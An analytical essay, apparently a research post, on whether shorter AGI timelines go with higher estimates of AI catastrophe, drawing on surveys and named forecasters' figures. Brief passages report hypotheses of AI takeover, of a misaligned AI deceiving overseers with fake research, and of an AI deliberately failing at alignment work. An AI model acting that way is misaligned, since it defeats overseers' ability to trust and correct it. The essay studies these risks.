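The most direct test is to ask every forecaster how high the risk would be if AGI arrived in 2030 and if it arrived in 2050. Suppose Pia is sure that AGI will arrive in 2030 and puts the risk at 30%, while Quinn is sure it will arrive in 2050 and puts the risk at 20%. We couldn't learn why they disagree from a survey that asked for only one date and one risk estimate.

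| | Pia: risk if 2030 | Pia: risk if 2050 | Quinn: risk if 2030 | Quinn: risk if 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the date matters | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Only outlook matters | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |

If only the date matters, Pia and Quinn should agree about the risk when they consider the same arrival year, but if only outlook matters, Pia should be more worried whichever year they consider. Researchers could survey people about when they expect advanced AI and how likely they think a catastrophe would be if it arrived in one particular year. The date itself couldn't explain a correlation between the two answers, because everyone would be judging the risk for the same year.

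Lifland's thread and the 2026 panel have done part of this, and both found that forecasters think early arrival or rapid progress raises the risk. But the panel's published medians don't show whether experts who consider rapid progress likely also give higher risks under both scenarios, as they would if a common outlook shaped their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute could check this in the individual answers. Its forecasters disagreed, for example, about whether early warning events would lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity, which is a disagreement about institutions more than dates.

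Researchers could also measure beliefs about takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and then calculate the correlation between timelines and risk among people who agree about both. In the first row of the path table, where outlook accounts for the whole correlation, r would shrink from −0.25 to zero if they measured outlook perfectly. But if half the variation in their outlook scores were noise, r would shrink only to about −0.14, and they might mistake the remaining correlation for a direct effect of timelines.

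Controlling for takeoff speed can cause the opposite error. Some forecasters think an early AGI would be dangerous because takeoff would be fast. If researchers compare only people who expect the same takeoff speed, they remove part of the effect they are trying to measure. The difficulty of alignment is a safer control when the question is how hard the problem is in itself, not whether anyone will solve it in time.

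Forecasts of unrelated risks can help test for a shared outlook without a theory of what that outlook is. If people with short AI timelines also give high estimates for nuclear war, a general outlook is probably involved. If they are worried only about AI, a general sense of doom can't explain the correlation, though a specific belief about AI still could. Asteroids make a poor comparison because nearly everyone gives the same tiny probability. Nuclear war is better, since the tournament's superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 a 4% chance, almost twice their figure for AI. However, AI might itself increase the risk of nuclear war. Karger's question about the Cold War avoids this problem because AI can't affect how close the world came to disaster in 1962.

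The last test is an experiment that changes only people's timelines. Researchers could give a random half of their forecasters new evidence that AGI will come sooner, then ask everyone for a date and a conditional risk. If the evidence moved the average date four years earlier and raised the average risk by four percentage points, each year earlier would add about one point of risk. If outlook were the whole explanation, the evidence would change the dates without changing the risks.

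Field's survey included an experiment, though he didn't design it for this purpose. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose passage described a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Field takes this as a sign that people hold their worldviews firmly.

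The result could also reflect the small size of the experiment. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, and the reading took less than five minutes. The passages differed in much more than their timelines, and Field didn't ask whether anyone's expected date had changed.

A better experiment would need far more people. If risk estimates varied as much as the safety leaders' did (a standard deviation of 24 points), researchers would need about 560 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference. They would need fewer if everyone answered both before and after seeing the evidence. Finding evidence that affects only timelines would be harder. For example, a report that AI has begun to speed up AI research is a reason to expect both earlier AGI and a fast takeoff, so a forecaster who raised her risk estimate after reading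 it might be responding to either.

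## Published views of individuals, and what happens when timelines change

AI progress since 2022 has persuaded many forecasters that AGI will come sooner than they thought. This allows a crude test of whether the date itself affects the risk, because if it does, those forecasters should have raised their risk estimates too. But few people have given both a timeline and a risk estimate more than once. Even a single published pair from a named person is rarer than the popularity of p(doom) suggests.

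### People who have given both numbers

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists p(doom) figures for nine well-known people, from 10–20% for Hinton to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The list doesn't include their timelines, and "doom" can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment.

The table below has five people who have given some version of both a timeline and a risk estimate. The other four took part in Lifland's forecasting thread, where they estimated the risk for each period in which AGI might arrive. A timeline counts as short if the person thinks AGI, or something close to it, is more likely than not by 2040. A risk estimate counts as high if it is at least 25%, the median estimate among the safety leaders surveyed in 2026.

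| Person | When | Timeline | Risk | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | July–September 2026 | 50% chance by the end of 2028 that AI research is automated | 70% chance of extinction or something close to it | Short, high |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down | About 50% chance of AI takeover if developers go as fast as they can | Short, high |
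| Dario Amodei | 2025 (risk), February 2026 (timeline) | 90% chance within ten years of "geniuses in a data center" | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | Short, high |
| Scott Alexander | About 2026 | 50% chance by 2034 of AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 20% for AI that wants to eliminate humanity and can't be stopped; 44% with other permanent losses | Short, low or high |
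| Eli Lifland | September 2022 | 50% chance of AGI by about 2050 | 50% chance of existential catastrophe | Long, high |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Lifland's thread | Not given | 28–53%, depending on when AGI arrives | High |
| Richard Korzekwa | Lifland's thread | Not given | 14–39% | Depends on timeline |
| Katja Grace | Lifland's thread | Not given | 4–12% | Low |
| Quintin Pope | Lifland's thread | Not given | 4–6% | Low |

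Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, gave his date as a personal guess. The 70% figure comes from a July podcast interview, by way of gcoleman86's Substack post *The OpenAI Whistleblower*. That is a weak source, but Kokotajlo had given *The New York Times* the same figure in June 2024.

Christiano helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, and joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes a takeover as AI systems being in charge of Earth as humans are today. Christiano's one-in-three figure is from a podcast summarized in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026). Amodei runs Anthropic, and by "geniuses" he means AI at the level of top human experts. His risk estimate appears in *How Would AI Actually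 Kill Us All?* (Hindustan Times), and his timeline appears in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (thezvi, 2026).

Of the last four people, only Korzekwa could change risk category by changing his timeline, so we can place the other three without knowing theirs. As long as Pope thinks AGI will arrive eventually, his overall risk estimate has to be between 4% and 6%, which counts as low even if he expects AGI next year. Greenblatt would count as high even with a timeline of 2070.

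Nobody in the table combines a long timeline with a low risk, though many people hold this view. Its best-known proponents tend to object to numerical risk estimates. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change the economy over decades and have argued that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. The closest match among people who gave numbers is the group of skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, who thought AI might take centuries to displace humans and put the risk by 2100 at 0.12%.

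### Two who don't fit the pattern

Alexander comes closest to combining a short timeline with a low risk. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he says the danger starts at a "point of no return", after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. His median estimate of the gap between AGI and that point is ten years. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and the point of no return comes around the late 2030s or early 2040s.

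Alexander argues that AI could do much of the safety work in between. An AI may not need to be smarter than the best human researchers to solve the alignment problem, since a company could run millions of copies for the equivalent of centuries of work. If such an AI exists before any AI that could defeat humanity, it can solve the problem in time. Even a misaligned AI would have a reason to do this research well, so that its successor shares its goals. But it would have to do the good research in secret and show people a fake version, and Alexander thinks people could plausibly catch it. He also finds current language models surprisingly friendly.

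On this view, a rushed decade after AGI would be alarming, but a short wait before it isn't especially so. Alexander thinks p(doom) would be 20 percentage points lower with a very good alignment team that has years to work than with a mediocre one rushed by its company. If companies did only as much safety work as ordinary commercial incentives encourage, he would raise his p(doom) from 20% to 50%. He also worries that alignment may be harder to automate than other research, because success is hard to score, and that a misaligned AI might fail at it on purpose. Most alignment specialists are more pessimistic than he is, and he suspects this is partly because he doesn't understand the techniques well enough to see their flaws.

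His estimate of 20% is low, but it covers only the outcome in which AI wants humanity gone. If that doesn't happen, he gives a 30% chance that humanity permanently loses most of its potential in another way, such as a dictatorship, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic on the way to superintelligence. The total is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 44%, well above the safety leaders' median.

Lifland's 2022 forecast has the opposite combination. He still put the risk at 45% if AGI arrives after 2060, because he expected extra time to help in only some of the scenarios where things go well.

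Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is more hopeful about a long wait. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), he writes that humanity's prospects would be fairly good if it reached 2050 without handing the planet to AI or causing some other huge disaster. He also recalls Kokotajlo saying that he would be much less pessimistic about superintelligence built after 2030 than before then. But Harms's hope depends on avoiding disaster until 2050 as well as on the passage of time. A world could meet this condition by building powerful AI in the 2030s and keeping control of it, which is different from AGI first arriving in 2050.

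### Why a list of famous people can't give a correlation

Only Kokotajlo, Alexander and Lifland gave a year with a 50% chance. If we use 2028, 2034 and 2050 for the dates and 70%, 20% and 50% for the risks, the correlation (r) between date and risk is −0.15. Counting Alexander's other permanent losses raises his risk to 44% and changes r to −0.54. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) put Lifland's estimate at 35%, six months after his thread. Also using that figure in place of his 50% changes r to −0.86. All of these risk figures are defensible, so the result depends on which we choose. Three people are too few to settle the question, but a longer list would have the same problem for each person.

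Christiano's estimates show how far apart one person's figures can be. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* sets out the numbers he gave in 2023:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| AI takes over | 22% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI | 46% |

Astral Codex Ten's list from March 2023 has him at 10–20%, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* has him at 46%. The 46% is also from 2023 and is for a broader question, so the difference doesn't show that he had become far more worried by 2025.

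Risk estimates with deadlines are similarly hard to interpret. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he sees a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He must therefore think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will be capable of this within a decade. But his estimate is consistent with thinking that such AI is nearly certain to arrive by then and fairly safe, or that it is unlikely to arrive but nearly always fatal if it does.

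The people on such lists are also an unrepresentative sample. The nine estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* have a median of 46%, using the midpoint of any range, while the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey said 5%. Journalists have little reason to ask someone who finds the question silly for a p(doom), and people like Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't give one.

Famous forecasters also don't form their views independently, although a correlation counts each of them as a separate observation. Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on timelines, and sides with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's earlier ones. Lifland and Kokotajlo work together and publish joint forecasts.

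Finally, whether a timeline is short depends on when someone states it. Lifland's forecast of 2050 looks late now, but machine-learning researchers surveyed in the same year gave HLMI a 50% chance by about 2060. In a table that mixes statements from 2022 and 2026, the differences between people partly reflect when they made their statements.

### Four surveys of machine-learning researchers

Repeated surveys avoid some of these problems, because they ask large groups similar questions several years apart. Zhang and colleagues ran the 2019 survey and reported it in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The other three are from the AI Impacts series.

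| Survey year | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2019 | 2076 among researchers recontacted from 2016, who had earlier said 2062 | 2% |
| 2022 | About 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% |

Two of the three changes are what we would expect if shorter timelines go with higher risk. Between 2016 and 2019, the expected date moved later and the risk estimate fell. By 2022, the date had moved earlier and the risk estimate had risen. But both changes depend on the 2019 survey, which a different team ran with a somewhat different definition of human-level AI. Without that survey, the researchers' expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 years in 2023, while the median risk was 5% in both years.

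The 2022 and 2023 surveys are the easiest to compare because Grace and colleagues repeated many of the same questions. If everyone had accepted McAleese's guess of one percentage point per year, the 13-year change in the HLMI date would have raised the typical risk estimate from 5% to 18%. The estimate didn't rise that much, so most researchers evidently don't accept the guess.

A weaker relationship between timelines and risk estimates could easily have gone unnoticed. In Lifland's thread, Grace put the risk at 8% if AGI arrives between 2040 and 2060, and at 4% if it comes later. A researcher with similar views who moved her date from 2060 to 2047 might raise her estimate by two or three points. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so some would still answer 5% after a change that small.

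A median can also stay the same while the answers around it change. For example, if five researchers give risks of 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% one year and 0%, 4%, 5%, 25% and 50% the next, the median stays at 5% but the mean rises from 7.2% to 16.8%. In the real surveys the mean fell between 2022 and 2023, so any change among the most worried respondents that the median hid was probably downward. The mean may also have fallen because different people responded.

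For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, to rate how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The experts' mean rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, but a small average change can conceal larger individual ones. Across the whole panel, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

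If the institute repeats its 2026 questions about catastrophe with the same panel, it will have the best evidence so far on how individuals' timelines and risk estimates change together. In a simplified example, progress to 2030 can only be slow or rapid, and an expert shares the panel's median estimates of the risk by 2100, which are 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If she raises her chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, her overall risk estimate should rise from 3.6% to 6.8%.

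The 2023 survey seems to be the latest survey of machine-learning researchers with published results, though AI Impacts released a reanalysis of its data in December 2024. Most of the evidence that shortened timelines arrived after 2023, so the published surveys end just before the period that would best test the link between timelines and expected risk.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

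The AI Futures Project has revised its timelines more often and more openly than almost anyone, and in both directions. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives within a few years and, in one ending, exterminates humanity in the 2030s. Kokotajlo's published figures from before and after the scenario are as follows.

| When | Kokotajlo's timeline | Risk estimate |
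|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 50% chance of AGI by 2027 | 70% |
| About the start of 2026 | AI replaces human software engineers at an AI company by late 2029 | |
| April 2026 | The same milestone by mid-2028 | |
| July–August 2026 | 50% chance before 2029 of AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | 70% |
| November 2026 | The same milestone probably in 2027 | |

The software-engineer dates are medians from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which reports that Lifland's medians moved by a similar amount. When the project lengthened its timelines, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* noted that the new outlook no longer included a prediction of whether or when AI might destroy humanity. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the dates slightly.

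The November revision was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

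They then estimated in several ways when AI would be able to replace the best human researchers. Simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The runs of their own model that matched the 1.7 figure gave an earlier median, February 2027, because the model also lets AI further speed up its own development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

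These headline forecasts are all dates, and the update's summary gives no new probability of catastrophe. According to the summary, companies are not on track to align AI of this kind, and letting a misaligned one improve itself would leave humanity in "an extremely bad position". That is clearly a warning of high risk, but it doesn't show whether the group sees more risk than it did in August.

In Lifland's thread, Kokotajlo put the risk of catastrophe at 90% if AGI arrives in 2025–2030, 75% if it arrives in the 2030s and 50% if it arrives later. Suppose he still held those views in the summer of 2026 and gave AGI an even chance of arriving before 2030. His overall estimate should then have been between 70%, if all the remaining probability was after 2040, and 83%, if it was all in the 2030s. The 70% he gave in July is at the bottom of that range. If he now gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving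 before 2030, his old figures imply an overall risk of at least 86%. If he still says 70%, he has probably become less worried about early AGI than he was in the thread, unless he means something different by catastrophe.

The unchanged 70% between 2024 and July 2026 is less informative because his dates moved by only a few years. If a fifth of his probability had moved from one side of 2030 to the other, his risk would have changed by 0.2 × 15, or three points, which would not show in a figure he rounds to the nearest ten.

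Lifland's timeline has changed far more, from about 2050 to AI researchers being replaceable in 2027. But he would need to raise his risk estimate by only about ten percentage points to be consistent with his 2022 figures.

### Christiano's estimates rose

Christiano is the clearest case of someone who now expects powerful AI sooner and also sounds more alarmed. On Patel's podcast, he said the most obvious mistake in his past predictions was underestimating the speed of progress. He said recent news of AI's performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and the recent reports from METR and Anthropic, had changed his mind further. He now thinks the risk of losing control of AI within the next year is closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down.

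Much of that increase could come from Christiano expecting superintelligence sooner. A one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, multiplied by a 50% chance of takeover, is about 17%, which fits "significantly above 10%". In 2023 he could have thought superintelligence equally dangerous and still put the risk for the following year close to zero, because he didn't expect it to exist by then. thezvi says that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is very close to the one he might have described in 2016.

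His estimate of the long-run risk has probably risen, but we can't tell by how much because his two figures rest on different assumptions. The 22% chance of takeover he gave in 2023 allowed for whatever precautions he expected people to take, while the 50% he gave in 2026 assumes they build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the true probability is much lower, though he calls it "exceptionally high" even with realistic policies, and he says any number is a subjective opinion.

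When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, he said that he "now" saw a meaningful near-term risk because of both the recent path of capabilities and "the continued difficulty of alignment", according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He also argued that an abrupt takeoff would make alignment harder. His timeline was still very uncertain. Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people* reports that he thought fully automated AI research could be anywhere from several months to several years away.

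Some estimates rise for reasons that have little to do with AI progress. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s why* updates an estimate of 3.38% from a year earlier. The forecaster had first calculated a risk of about 37.5% from 11 separate claims, found it too high, and applied several corrections for bias to reach 3.38%. The rise to 17.42% came partly from new probabilities for some of those claims. When corrections can reduce an estimate by a factor of 11, a change in forecasters' confidence in their own judgment can move the published number more than any news about timelines.

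### Why risk can fall while timelines shorten

Impressive AI progress can shorten people's timelines and also make them more hopeful. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, held soon after GPT-4 came out, three of the concerned participants lowered their risk estimates because policymakers had begun to pay attention. We don't know whether those three had also shortened their timelines, but they were responding to the same progress that led others to do so.

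The same mechanism could have operated in 2026, when governments responded to AI more forcefully. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The institute notes that in June, days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models already on sale. Yet Christiano became more worried over the same months, and Kokotajlo told the Senate that the heads of the leading companies had agreed to slow down but hadn't meaningfully done it. These events would reassure a forecaster who had expected no response, but not one who had counted on a strong one.

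Progress can also change what people think AGI will be like. In *My AI Vibes are Shifting*, the writer says he became less worried partly because today's systems learn from human text, a reason Forethought also gives. But he adds that training a model on slightly bad behavior, such as writing faulty code, can make it misbehave in many other ways.

News of fast progress also makes some hopeful futures less likely. Before 2026, much of a forecaster's optimism might have come from futures where AI stalls short of human level, or where companies and governments prepare carefully well in advance. As she lowers the probability of those futures, her overall estimate of the risk rises, even if she also considers the worst futures less likely and AGI itself no more dangerous than before.

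We therefore can't tell from a change in someone's p(doom) how much of it came from the new date. The 35 people who filled in every period in Lifland's thread could help by filling it in again. Suppose one of them still puts the risk at 60% if AGI arrives in 2025–2030, but now thinks arrival in that period is much more likely. Her overall estimate has then changed because of the date. If she has lowered the 60% to 40%, she has become less worried for some reason other than the date.
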